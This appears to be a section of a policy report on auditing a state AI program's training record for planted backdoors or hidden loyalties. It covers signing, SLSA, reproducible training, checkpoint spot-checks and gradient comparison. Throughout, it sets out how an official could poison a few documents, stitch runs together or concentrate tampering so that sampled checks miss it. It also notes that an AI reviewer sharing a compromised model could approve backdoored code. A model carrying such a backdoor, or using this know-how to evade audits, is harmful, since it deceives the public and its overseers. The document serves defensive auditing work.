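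The accompanying software comes from Sigstore, a project that provides free signing tools. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends entering each signature in a public log, so that a rogue insider can't secretly release a model in the company's name. A classified program would probably use a private log, which the format also allows, but that log would need outside witnesses. The latest version of the software as of May 2026, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), is labeled "Alpha", a term for early software.

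SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of graded requirements for how an organization produces software. *Supply Chain Robots, Electric Sheep, and SLSA* (Smith, 2025) summarizes its two tracks. The Build Track covers the step that turns source code into a finished program. At Level 1, the producer supplies a document stating who built the program, how, and from what. At Level 2, a hosted build service signs the document, and at Level 3 the service also isolates each build from others. The Source Track, added in version 1.2 in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), covers how people write and approve the code. Its four levels run from basic version control to review by two people.

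Google (2023) proposed treating a training run as a build, with data and code going in and weights coming out. The comparison is useful, but a Level 3 build record can leave out some of the inputs. The improvements Smith hopes for beyond Level 3 include builds that others can repeat to confirm the record and a complete list of dependencies. SLSA's *Current activities* describes tracks for dependencies and for the machines that run the build. These would help with the tampered library, but both are still drafts.

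SLSA has a more basic limit when a state program's own leaders are under suspicion. SLSA states that it doesn't address organizations that intentionally produce malicious software, and that it offers no solution for such producers when their source code is closed. It can reduce the risk from a rogue employee in an organization the user already trusts.

The rules on deletion rest on the same assumption. Under SLSA's *Source*, which sets out the requirements for the Source Track, an organization may remove code from its history only to meet legal or privacy obligations. It must document its removal process, and should log each removal and require two people to trigger it, but it may keep those logs private. A minister could have code removed on a legal pretext, but an outsider who had kept a later version's identifier would notice, because common systems such as Git link versions in a kind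 of hash chain.

Engineers can combine these documents using in-toto, a common format for signed claims. An in-toto statement identifies a file by its hash and attaches a claim about it, such as "this office built these weights from these inputs". A software developer writing as ralphbean notes in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that model signatures, SLSA build records and lists of a model's components can all take this form. The reviewer could then match them by hash.

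### AI bills of materials

In October 2023 the US Army asked companies how it could automatically produce a bill of materials, or list of parts, for AI models (*PEO IEW&S Automated Artificial Intelligence Bill Of Materials for AI/ML Ops*, 2023). The request was for Project Linchpin, which was to provide the Army with environments and services for AI systems. According to DefenseScoop, the Army called the list "a novel concept" that needed industry feedback to mature.

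*Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes the AI bill of materials (AIBOM) the Army had in mind. It would list the components needed to build, train, validate and configure a model, and the supply relationships between them. This would cover more of the reviewer's entries than a signature on the finished weights does.

A list can be false, however, and Sharif writes in a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, provide no cryptographic way to verify the model history they describe. Someone checking an ordinary program's list can often rebuild the program and compare the result, but Aguirre and Millet argue that retraining a large model costs too much and may produce different weights. They conclude that a trusted system or outside party has to certify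 each step as it happens. In their prototype, a security chip certifies each step, but so far this works only for fine-tuning.

### Government guidance on data security

The most detailed official advice for government programs is the 2025 data guidance that the NSA wrote with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced version 1.0 on May 22 and encouraged federal agencies, owners of national security systems and defense companies, among others, to review it, but an agency could ignore the guidance.

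The guidance recommends a signed, append-only database of where data came from and how it changed, so that no single party can manipulate the data without detection. It also recommends signatures that future quantum computers could not forge, which suits a record that may have to last for decades. An agency that followed this advice would have many of the data entries the reviewer needs, but the guidance leaves most of the code, seeds and checkpoints to other rules.

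The guidance also makes later review harder. Under it, organizations should erase drives securely before reusing or retiring them, and may need to delete old data that is no longer relevant. This is ordinary good practice for protecting secrets, but it could mean that a technician lawfully erased the only copy of the fine-tuning data two years before the reviewer arrived. To remain open to review, a program needs a retention rule that overrides routine deletion, and a log entry for every erasure.

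### Code and data from AI agents

Under the NSA guidance, the person who changes the data should sign the change, and at the highest level of the SLSA Source Track, two trusted people must approve each code change. But by 2026 the author of a change is often an AI agent, a model that carries out a series of steps, such as editing files and running tests, with little supervision. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of the coding tool Claude Code, who reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. Agents can also write training examples, design reinforcement learning tasks and adjust filters.

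If an AI agent works through an engineer's account, the log will list the engineer as the author of code she may never have read. Giving each agent its own account and signing key would avoid this. The key identifies only the account, so the program also has to log which model was running, what instructions it had, who gave it the task and which files it read. A reviewer could then distinguish an engineer who asked for a biased filter from an agent that produced one unprompted.

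For an agent that runs on the program's own machines, the log can include the hash of its weights. If an outside company runs the model, the program may have only the name and version that the company reports. The program can still keep the full instructions and outputs, and ask the company for a signed statement of which weights it used.

Approval is harder to handle than authorship. The SLSA requirements define a trusted person as a human, but they allow an organization to permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review. Their examples are simple tools, such as one that copies code from one place to another. To qualify, a robot must have an identity and code that no single person can influence. A general-purpose agent is unlikely to meet this requirement, because whoever writes its instructions can change what it does. An organization that exempted one anyway would let a single official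 put code into the training system without a second person's approval.

Suppose agents in the state program submit 400 changes a day and a careful review takes 15 minutes. Having people review each change twice would take 200 hours a day, the full-time work of 25 people. The program might use a second agent as the reviewer instead, but if both agents run on the same model, a hidden loyalty in that model could affect both the code and its approval. The log should therefore state whether a human or an agent approved each change and, for an agent, which model it used. If that model later comes under suspicion, the log would show every change that no human checked.

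## Repeating a training run exactly

The reviewer can test a program's record by training the model again from the recorded inputs and comparing the resulting weights with the deployed ones. The conclusions she can draw depend on how closely the two sets match.

### Three grades of reproducibility

The strictest grade of reproduction is bit-for-bit identity. All one trillion weights match the original, so the two files have the same hash. If the reviewer repeats the whole run and gets this result, the recorded inputs account for every weight in the model, and she can rule out unlogged fine-tuning. Any poisoned documents that shaped the model are somewhere in the record.

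A weaker grade is agreement within a tolerance. The reviewer measures the distance between the two sets of weights and accepts the record if it is below a limit. She can then rule out a large departure from the record, such as a different dataset for half the run, but not a change that shifts the weights by less than the limit.

The weakest grade is similar behavior, where the retrained model gets about the same test scores as the original. This shows that the recorded recipe can produce a model of that quality, and little more. A model with a backdoor and one without it could score the same on every test that lacks the trigger.

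The reviewer also has to consider which machines she will use. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Gensyn, calls a computation deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine, and reproducible only if it also gives the same result on different hardware. The program's own engineers may need only determinism, but a reviewer using different chips three years later needs reproducibility.

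### Why identical inputs give different weights

Computers do most training arithmetic in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest, so the sum of several numbers can depend on the order in which they are added. Suppose a calculator keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

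In the common 32-bit format, the order in which numbers are added can change the result. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example in which 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 comes to about 0.200000003, while 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 comes to about 0.200000018. Training involves an enormous number of sums, and each step starts from the weights the last one produced, so tiny differences build up.

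Most developers train on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that split a long sum among thousands of parallel units and then combine the partial results. GPU models differ in the number and size of these units, so they add the numbers in different orders. The order can vary even on a single chip, because some software adds each partial result to a shared total as soon as it is ready, and small delays in fetching data from memory change which result comes first.

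Donaghy and colleagues describe several other causes:

- Some chips multiply and add in one instruction and round once, while others round after each operation.
- Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, but NVIDIA's keep them by default.
- The same random seed produces different sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU.
- Conventional data-loading software changes the order of the documents when the number of machines changes, for instance after a hardware failure.

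Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using the same software version, the same seed and settings meant to make training deterministic. Each type gave the same result every time, but the three types produced three different models, with accuracies from 89.9 to 90.7 percent. A seed alone does not even guarantee that reruns of one configuration will agree. Seeded reruns in *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) still differed slightly in their prediction errors, and rounding could decide whether a run stalled.

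Unless a program has dealt with these causes, a reviewer can learn very little from a mismatch, because retraining from an accurate record would also fail to reproduce the weights.

### Logging the rounding

One apparent remedy is to calculate with extra digits and then round off the unreliable ones. This usually works, but it fails when a result lies close to the boundary between two rounded values. In another example from Srivastava and colleagues, three numbers add up to 23.3828144 in one order and 23.3828125 in another. Rounded to a 16-bit format, these become 23.390625 and 23.375, so a difference in the sixth decimal place grows into one in the second.

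Their solution is to have the trainer log such cases. The trainer calculates in a 64-bit format, rounds the output of each layer of the model to 32 bits, and logs whether it rounded up or down whenever a result is near a rounding boundary. An auditor with a different GPU repeats the calculation and rounds in the logged direction where there is one. Both sides also hash their checkpoints into a Merkle tree. If their top hashes differ, a search down the tree finds the first checkpoint on which they disagree, and a judge has to repeat only the training between the previous checkpoint and that one.

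The rounding-log method was tested by training an image classifier with 23 million parameters from scratch and by fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The auditor obtained exactly the trainer's weights with every pairing of the three GPU types. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. For GPT-2, the compressed log took 18 to 20 megabytes per training step, while saving the model's weights would have taken 2.78 gigabytes per step. A rival method, in which the trainer produces a cryptographic proof and needs no auditor, took 22 minutes for one step of a network with 10 million parameters. Training and auditing a comparable step with the rounding log took 6 seconds.

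A dishonest trainer could falsify the log, but doing so would give the trainer little control over the result. The auditor needed to copy only about 20 to 25 roundings per step, and would still train on the agreed data with the agreed settings, whatever the log contained. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that a trainer could not plant a backdoor of its choice this way, although they want more research on what a trainer could achieve by falsifying the log.

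The method would be hard to use on the example's national model, because the log grows with the amount of data. Each GPT-2 step processed 512 tokens, so the log took up about 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the log for 20 trillion tokens would take up 700 petabytes, 50 times as much as the example's 1,000 checkpoints. A trillion-parameter model would need far more per token than GPT-2. Every large model must also be trained across many GPUs, which Srivastava and colleagues left to future work.

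### Fixing the order of the arithmetic

Developers of large models have since made their chips add in a fixed order instead. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek did this for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Each parallel unit now writes to its own area of memory instead of adding to a shared total as it finishes, and a later step adds up the areas in a set order. DeepSeek reports "minimal performance overhead". It wanted deterministic training mainly so that its own engineers could reproduce faults and find their causes more easily.

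According to *DASH* (2026), deterministic training is becoming standard practice in the industry, but it can lower throughput by up to 37.9 percent in a widely used program for attention, the operation that relates the tokens of a text to one another. Better scheduling recovers part of this loss.

Fixing the order of addition on one type of chip does not make its results match those from another type. Gensyn tried to solve this harder problem with Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. Gensyn's software uses the same order of addition on all hardware. Where chips differ in what they can do, it limits them all to what the least capable can do, so NVIDIA's GPUs drop extremely small numbers because Apple's do. It computes each random number directly from the seed and a position, and the order of the documents from the seed and the list of data, so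 neither depends on the number of machines.

Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can load a checkpoint on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor, repeat the next step and compare its hash with the published one. Engineering problems split the original run into seven parts. After each restart, the cluster repeated some earlier steps, and Gensyn checked their hashes against those from the first attempt.

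The run took 27.8 days of training on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues estimate that their software was about five times slower than optimized standard software, not counting the hashing. Hashing took about 6 seconds of a typical 28-second step, because the software first had to copy the data out of the GPUs' memory. Partly because of this overhead, Gensyn trained Open-1B on only a tenth of the tokens used for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of tests where OLMo 2 1B averaged 31.9.

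Open-1B is strong evidence that a developer can make pretraining exactly repeatable across different chips, since outsiders can test the claim. But the model is tiny by current standards, and Gensyn has not shown what the method would cost at a trillion parameters. A state program could save much of the expense by making its training deterministic only on the type of chip it uses, as DeepSeek did, but the reviewer would then need access to that type of chip.

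### Accepting small differences

If a program took none of these precautions, the reviewer may have to accept a rerun that matches the original only within a tolerance. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation. It assumes that two honest runs never produce the same weights, because each starts from different random values. This is true of most runs whose developers did not plan for exact repetition, but not of all runs. Recording the seed removes the difference in starting values, and Open-1B shows that software can deal with the other causes.

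In SciCheck, the trainer commits to the data and settings before the run and to the checkpoints during it. The verifier trains a separate model under the same settings, repeats short stretches of that training and measures how far the results drift. The tolerance is ten times the largest drift, or a fixed minimum if that is higher. The verifier then repeats ten randomly chosen 50-step stretches of the trainer's run and rejects the run if any result differs by more than the tolerance.

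Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck on three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. It rejected every run in which the trainer had corrupted 10 percent or more of the training examples, but it also rejected up to 4.4 percent of honest runs, depending on the kind of network. Checking a run took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier had to train a model too.

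The tolerance can be very loose. For one kind of network, whose calculations did not repeat exactly, it ranged from 5 to 84 percent of the distance the weights moved during a segment. One dishonest run passed although the trainer had skipped the last 15 steps of a segment that the verifier repeated. Poisoning a few documents changes the weights far less than skipping those steps. One segment of the example's run uses about 20 million documents, and the effect of a single poisoned document would almost certainly fall within such a tolerance.

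### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat than pretraining because the model generates its own training data during the run. Software chooses each token of an answer at random, according to probabilities the model computes. If rounding changes a probability from 0.50000 to 0.49999, the random draw may select a different token, and the rest of the answer can change with it. The new answer may receive a different score, which moves the weights in a different direction.

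The probabilities also depend on what else the chip is doing. AI systems compute many answers together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the arithmetic. In a busy system, the batch depends on which requests are waiting at that moment. In the experiments in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), NVIDIA GPUs gave identical results when the chip model, software, number format and division of the model among chips stayed the same, but changing the batch size often changed the results. *Detent* (2026) presents a way to make results independent of the batch at close to normal speed.

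Many developers use one program to generate answers and another to update the weights. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows that two such programs can compute noticeably different probabilities from the same weights, and describes a method that makes the probabilities identical.

None of this makes the timing of a training run repeatable. To keep their chips busy, developers often let some machines generate new answers while others are still updating the weights, so the content of the next update depends on which machines finish first. DeepSeek's scheduler can also interrupt any job at any time to make room for a more urgent one.

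Outside tools return results that the program does not control. A web search, for example, may return different pages from one week to the next. Even automatic tests for programming exercises can give different results when they are repeated. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) ran the tests for each of 2,438 exercises three times and discarded the 166 exercises whose results were not the same every time. It also froze a copy of the software packages that the model might download. Some of the remaining tests still varied because the computer did not always list files in the same order.

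A program can avoid much of this difficulty by logging what happened. DeepSeek saves every token as the model produces it, along with every command that an agent gives in its test environment and the result. If the state program did the same, the reviewer could treat the logged answers as fixed data and repeat only the updates to the weights. But an official could have put answers into the log that the model never wrote. To check, the reviewer would have to regenerate the answers from the checkpoint of that time, which she could do exactly only if the program had also made generation repeatable. She could not check an old web search at all unless someone else had kept a copy of the results.

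### Reproducible builds and open models

Software developers already use exact repetition to catch tampering. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Outsiders can then build the program themselves and compare its hash with that of the official version. This can expose code that an intruder added on the official build server, unless the tools everyone uses are compromised too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) reports that the projects behind the free operating systems Debian, Tails and NixOS have put substantial effort into reproducible builds.

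This protection comes from the number of unconnected people who can do the check, since the source code is public and a home computer can build most programs. But few organizations have enough chips to train a large model, and a state may classify the training data, so the inquiry's reviewer and one or two laboratories with security clearance might be the only outsiders who could try to repeat a training run.

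Existing standards for open models do not require exact repetition. The Open Source AI Definition of October 2024 requires developers to release the code, the weights and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. This requirement is closest to the weakest of the three grades. The highest class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework goes further by including the raw datasets, intermediate checkpoints and log files. Hatta points out that even someone with all of this might not get identical weights.

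Switzerland's Apertus, a language model developed by two public universities and the national supercomputing center, shows how much a publicly funded program can disclose. Donaghy and colleagues count it among the models whose developers released the data and the training recipe along with the weights. They say that an outsider with enough computing power could use these to train a similar model, but its weights would differ slightly because the original training was not exactly repeatable. If they are right, nobody can reproduce the weights of Apertus exactly. Gensyn has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion follows from the way standard training software works. A Swiss member of parliament who suspected a hidden bias could search the published data for its source, but could not prove by retraining that the released weights came from that data.

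### The price of a full repeat

Even a perfectly repeatable run takes as much computing to repeat in full as it did the first time. The example's run occupied tens of thousands of chips for 100 days, so the inquiry would need a cluster of that size for just as long. With a fivefold slowdown like Gensyn's, the original run and the repeat would each take 500 days. Open-1B is several hundred times smaller, but a single H100 would still need more than three years to repeat its training. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to check a few steps each, and most other proposals also rely on repeating only a sample of the run.

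After three years, the program may have scrapped the original chips, and the old software may not run on new ones. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) partly solve this problem by repeating NVIDIA chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. They used a series of tests to work out how the chips round and in what order they add, and confirmed the method for three chip designs. It does not slow down the original training, so a reviewer could apply it to a run whose developers never expected an audit. Matrix multiplication accounts for most, but not all, of the arithmetic in training, and ordinary processors are far slower than GPUs, so the method is better suited to a few disputed steps than to a whole run.

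A program could also store some of its original machines, with their software, under another institution's control. A few machines can repeat the whole cluster's work only if the training software lets them process each chip's share in turn and add up the results in the original order. Gensyn built Open-1B's software to do this, and a state program would have to do the same before its run began.

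## Checking a training record without repeating the whole run

The inquiry is unlikely to get tens of thousands of chips for another 100 days, but the reviewer can repeat any of the run's 1,000 segments on its own. She starts from the checkpoint at the beginning of the segment and compares her result with the checkpoint at the end.

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed this check, which they called proof-of-learning, in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. A developer could hand over a series of checkpoints as evidence of having trained it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that the check only had to withstand a cheat who used less computing than the original training. A state that falsifies its own record is not limited to using less. Other researchers later found ways to forge proofs that pass the check.

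### The odds of catching a false segment

A segment is false if the recorded data and settings do not lead from its starting checkpoint to the next one. Secret tampering may leave only one false segment in the record. Suppose an official secretly adds documents to the training data for segment 421. The checkpoint at the end of that segment is poisoned, but the staff train honestly from it, so rerunning segments 422 to 1,000 reproduces their recorded checkpoints.

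If the record has f false segments and the reviewer repeats n segments chosen at random, the chance that she misses every false one is the number of ways to choose n segments from the 1,000 − f honest ones, divided by the number of ways to choose n from all 1,000. The chance that she repeats at least one false segment is then:

| False segments in the record | If she repeats 50 | If she repeats 200 |
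|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 100 | 99.6% | almost 100% |

Repeating 50 of the 1,000 segments would occupy the original cluster for five days. That is enough to expose a program that invented a tenth of its record, but an official who tampered with only one segment would escape detection 19 times out of 20. To have a 95 percent chance of finding that segment, the reviewer would have to repeat 950 segments.

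The program must not know in advance which segments will be checked, or it could tamper with only the others. It therefore has to commit to every checkpoint first, and the inquiry can then draw the segments in a public lottery.

The table also assumes that repeating a false segment always exposes it. This holds if the program made its run exactly repeatable. Otherwise, the effect of a few extra documents could fall within the tolerance that the reviewer must allow for hardware differences.

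### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi and colleagues looked for checks that take little enough compute to apply to every segment. They defined a Proof-of-Training-Data as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. The developer hands over a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. With high probability, the verifier should accept an honest transcript and reject a false one. Choi and colleagues do not claim to have proved that their own tests meet this standard, because the theory of deep learning is too undeveloped. Instead, they list known ways to falsify a transcript and show how to detect them.

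They keep the repetition of segments as the most reliable check, to be used where other tests raise suspicion. Call the recorded checkpoints at the start and end of a segment Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ, and the verifier's own result Ŵᵢ. The reproduction error is the distance between the two results, divided by the average distance that the weights moved:

error = dist(Ŵᵢ, Wᵢ) ÷ ½[dist(Ŵᵢ, Wᵢ₋₁) + dist(Wᵢ, Wᵢ₋₁)]

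If both results lie 10 units from the starting checkpoint and 0.2 units from each other, the error is 0.2/10, or 0.02. The segment passes if its error is below a limit that honest repetition would rarely exceed. A lower limit catches more tampering but rejects more honest segments.

#### The memorization test

The cheaper test uses a side effect of training. Just after a model has trained on a document, it predicts that document slightly better than similar documents it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure the advantage with the loss, a number that is higher when the model's predictions are worse. For a document d and a checkpoint W, memorization is:

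M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

Held-out documents come from the same collection, but the developer keeps them out of training. The jump in memorization over segment i is:

ΔM = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the model's average loss before segment 421 is 2.50 on held-out documents and 2.49 on a document from that segment, so M is 0.01. After the segment, the losses are 2.49 and 2.40, so M is 0.09 and the jump is 0.08. One document could show such a jump by chance. But if a large sample of the segment's documents shows its largest jump at another checkpoint, or no jump at all, the model probably didn't train on them at the recorded time.

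The same measurement gives an upper limit on how much of the recorded data the program skipped. The verifier finds the cutoff below which the lowest tenth of the jumps among held-out documents fall. About 10 percent of documents not used in training should fall below this cutoff, and a much smaller share of those used in training should. If 1 percent of the segment's documents fall below it, the program can have skipped at most about a tenth of the segment's documents (1 ÷ 10). If 5 percent do, it may have skipped up to half. The estimate assumes that the skipped documents were a random selection, and a high figure is only a reason to repeat the segment.

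Memorization also helps expose a record stitched together from two runs. An official might present the first 400 checkpoints of a clean run followed by the last 600 of a poisoned one. The weights would jump by an unusual distance at the join, and the later checkpoints would show no memorization of the documents from the segments just before the join. The official could invent intermediate checkpoints to spread out the jump, but these would fail the memorization test because no training produced them.

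The test cannot reveal documents missing from the record, because the verifier has no copy of them to measure. To detect these, Choi and colleagues compare how far the weights moved in each segment. In one experiment they secretly added 50 percent more text of the same kind to one segment, and in another they added 5 percent more data of a different kind (computer code). In both cases the weights moved noticeably further than in neighboring segments.

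#### A seed derived from the data

An official who wants to hide how a model was made could also work backwards from the finished weights and invent a harmless history that leads to them. The official could choose starting weights close to the finished ones and claim they were random, or could write or reorder documents so that each training step moves the weights closer to the finished ones. A verifier who repeated the invented training run would still get the finished weights.

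Choi and colleagues block both methods by taking the random seed out of the developer's hands. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes end to end, adds a number r and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

The seed s then determines the starting weights, the order of the documents and which documents the developer holds out. The developer may choose r, a 32-bit number, to run several experiments on the same data. A verifier can recompute the seed from the hashes without seeing the documents.

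A forger must know what the weights will be at step 42,050 to compose a document that pushes them in a particular direction at that step. But changing one character of one document changes the seed, which gives the model different starting weights and moves every document to a different place in the run, so the forger has no better method than repeated guessing. The argument that nobody can find a convenient set of starting weights is informal, and Choi and colleagues note that it fails for some very simple models, which end up with the same weights wherever they start.

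The rule also helps reveal later deletions. If the ministry removes 250 documents from the archive after training and presents the rest as the complete dataset, the shortened list gives a different seed, and so an order unrelated to the one the model followed. To test the order, the verifier samples documents from each segment and counts how many show a jump above the median for the whole dataset. About half will if the order is wrong, compared with clearly more than half if it is right. The test would expose the deletion even if the program had never published a hash of its data. An official can evade the test by leaving the 250 documents off the list from the start and mixing them in during the run, because the seed depends only on the listed data.

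If data arrives in installments, the developer can compute a new seed for each installment, which would suit a program that commits to its documents one segment at a time.

#### Results and admitted limits

Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, 18 in all. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to one billion parameters. The memorization effect appeared in both families and was stronger in larger models. It was weaker towards the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

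The new tests need only 1 percent of the documents in each segment. They take the equivalent of four loss calculations per sampled document, and each calculation requires about a third of the computing used to train on that document, so the total is 4 × ⅓ × 1 percent, or about 1.3 percent of the computing used in the original run. For the example run, this would be about 31 hours on the original cluster, not counting any segments the reviewer then decides to repeat.

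These tests would detect many large frauds, but Choi and colleagues state that the tests cannot detect small additions of data and therefore cannot reveal backdoors inserted that way. The smallest addition they report detecting was 5 percent of a segment. In the example, that is a million documents, 4,000 times the 250 that the reviewer may be looking for. An attacker could also alter the weights directly by a small amount, or disguise a large change by temporarily using smaller training steps than the record states.

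The method does not cover reinforcement learning, because nobody can derive a seed beforehand from data that the model has yet to write.

### Checking steps while the model trains

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, move the repetition into the training run itself. A recording program runs on the developer's machines alongside the training software. For each step, it does the following:

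1. It records a hash of the batch of data and short fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's state.
2. The training software carries out the step.
3. The program records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
4. It makes a random draw based on everything recorded so far. In 1 percent of cases, it restores the earlier state, repeats the step and compares the results.
5. It signs the entry, links it by hash to the previous one, and discards the signing key in favor of a new one.

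The developer commits to each step's result before learning whether the program will repeat that step. Any repetition happens immediately on the same machines, so nobody has to reproduce the results on different chips three years later. The reviewer needs little computing power to check the signed record and confirm that it contains the finished model's fingerprint.

Hashing the full weights at every step would be slow, so the program makes the fingerprint by combining the numbers in each weight matrix in fixed, randomly chosen ways. Liu and Sharma prove that a change confined to a few weights will almost certainly alter the fingerprint. A change designed to preserve the fingerprint has to involve many weights, so a spot check of individual weights is more likely to find it. In a test on a model with 100 million parameters, Liu and Sharma searched for changes that would alter its behavior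 but not its fingerprint, and the check detected every one.

They tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the setting where it performed best, it added at most 19 percent to training time and 11 percent to memory use.

#### Evidence that a text was not used

Liu and Sharma say their record can also show that the developer did not use a particular text. The recording program hashes every fixed-length sequence of consecutive tokens in each batch. To check for an article, the reviewer hashes it the same way and searches the record for those hashes. If they are absent, and no step used unrecorded data, the model did not train on that wording.

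An inquiry could use the searchable hashes to test a specific accusation. If a former contractor hands over a propaganda text and claims that it went into the model, the reviewer can search for it without access to the rest of the data. But the search finds only matching wording, because a paraphrase has different hashes. She cannot use it to find every text that praises a minister, for example. The hashes also create a problem for a secret program, because anyone who holds the record can test whether a particular leaked cable was in the training data.

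#### The remaining gap for small additions

The absence of a hash from the record is good evidence that the data was not used, but only if no training step used unrecorded data. To check this, the program repeats just one step in a hundred. If k steps used unrecorded data, the chance that the program repeats at least one of them is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. Liu and Sharma report almost certain detection of poisoning on a scale that other researchers have found effective, but in their experiments they spread the altered data evenly over the run.

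An official could instead concentrate the poisoned documents in fewer steps, since each step of the example's run uses about 200,000 documents. The chance of detection is 92 percent if 250 poisoned documents are spread over 250 steps, but only 1 percent if they are all in one step. One poisoned step may be too little to leave a lasting backdoor, but an official who used 20 steps would still have an 82 percent chance of escaping detection. The method is much more sensitive than the one by Choi and colleagues when it repeats an affected step, but it can still miss small additions. A program could repeat more steps, which would take more computation.

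The method also depends on the security of the recording program. Liu and Sharma assume that a cheating developer fully controls the training software, memory and storage, but cannot forge, copy or modify the part of the recorder that holds the keys. They protect that part by obfuscation, which scrambles the code to make it hard to understand. Their security proof relies on a stronger method, a cryptographic proof that the recorder ran correctly, and they describe obfuscation as a compromise for speed. That compromise is hard to accept when the suspect is a state, which can work on the recorder for years and may have an intelligence service skilled at reverse-engineering software.

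The verifier has to treat an abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise, a developer could keep starting again until none of the repeated steps happened to be a false one. This rule is difficult to apply in practice because long runs often stop for innocent reasons, as Gensyn's did. A state program would need a way to resume after a fault without giving officials an excuse to start again.

The design is not limited to pretraining, since the recorder can repeat any update that depends only on recorded inputs. But Liu and Sharma tested it only on pretraining. In reinforcement learning, someone would still have to check where the logged answers and scores came from.

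### Comparing gradients instead of weights

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the other weakness, the tolerance a verifier has to allow when a run doesn't repeat exactly. In its scenario, a company pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model, and the provider might skip work to save money or insert a backdoor.

The company first publishes the starting model, the data, the settings and the seeds. The provider trains the model, saves checkpoints at regular intervals and posts a Merkle top hash of them on a blockchain, a public log that many parties keep copies of. Once the provider has posted the hash, a public source of random numbers selects the intervals to check. A committee repeats the training for those intervals, and its members vote on whether to accept the result.

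Most earlier methods compare a repeated interval with the record by measuring the distance between the two sets of weights. A change that affects only a few weights can be hidden in this single number, and other parts of the training procedure can shrink the effect of tampering on the weights. Su and colleagues compare gradients instead. A gradient is the list of adjustments, one for each weight, that the training procedure calculates from a batch of data. The committee uses the same batch to compute one gradient at the recorded checkpoint and another at its own result, then looks at the whole distribution of differences between them.

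Su and colleagues repeated honest training on ten types of GPU to measure how much the results can differ, then set the limits at three times the largest differences they found. Even the stricter limits without this margin rejected at most 0.433 percent of honest steps. When they reused limits from one dataset for another, the highest false rejection rate was 1.1 percent.

In experiments with a language model of four billion parameters and three smaller models, the check caught every altered interval that the committee repeated. The alterations included dropping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, and changing a single token in the input. Su and colleagues also simulated a provider who knew the limits and nudged the model towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as they allowed:

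| Check that the provider had to pass | Success rate of the attack on the four-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Memorization test from Choi and colleagues | 86% |
| Distance between weights, intervals of one step | 0% |
| Distance between weights, intervals of 2,000 steps | 100% |
| Gradient comparison, intervals of 2,000 steps | 0% |

Su and colleagues built their own simplified versions of the rival checks, so other researchers should repeat the comparison. The results still suggest that gradients can narrow the gap that tolerance leaves, without the overhead of making a run exactly repeatable. The experiments did not test the case of a few poisoned documents among millions. For the four-billion-parameter model, the attacks and overhead estimates involved training only about 25 million of its parameters.

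Tampering between the repeated intervals can still go undetected. Su and colleagues recommend that the committee repeat 5 percent of the intervals, so a provider who tampers with one interval has a 95 percent chance of escaping detection, the same as the official in segment 421. The repeated intervals and the provider's record-keeping together add 14.3 percent to the computation.

Su and colleagues make up for this by requiring a deposit, about $493 in their example, which the provider loses if an interval fails. With a 5 percent chance of detection, their formula requires a deposit about 21 times what the provider would privately gain from successful cheating. This approach transfers poorly to politics, because no deposit would deter a minister who hoped to stay in power with the help of a loyal model, especially if the deposit were public money.

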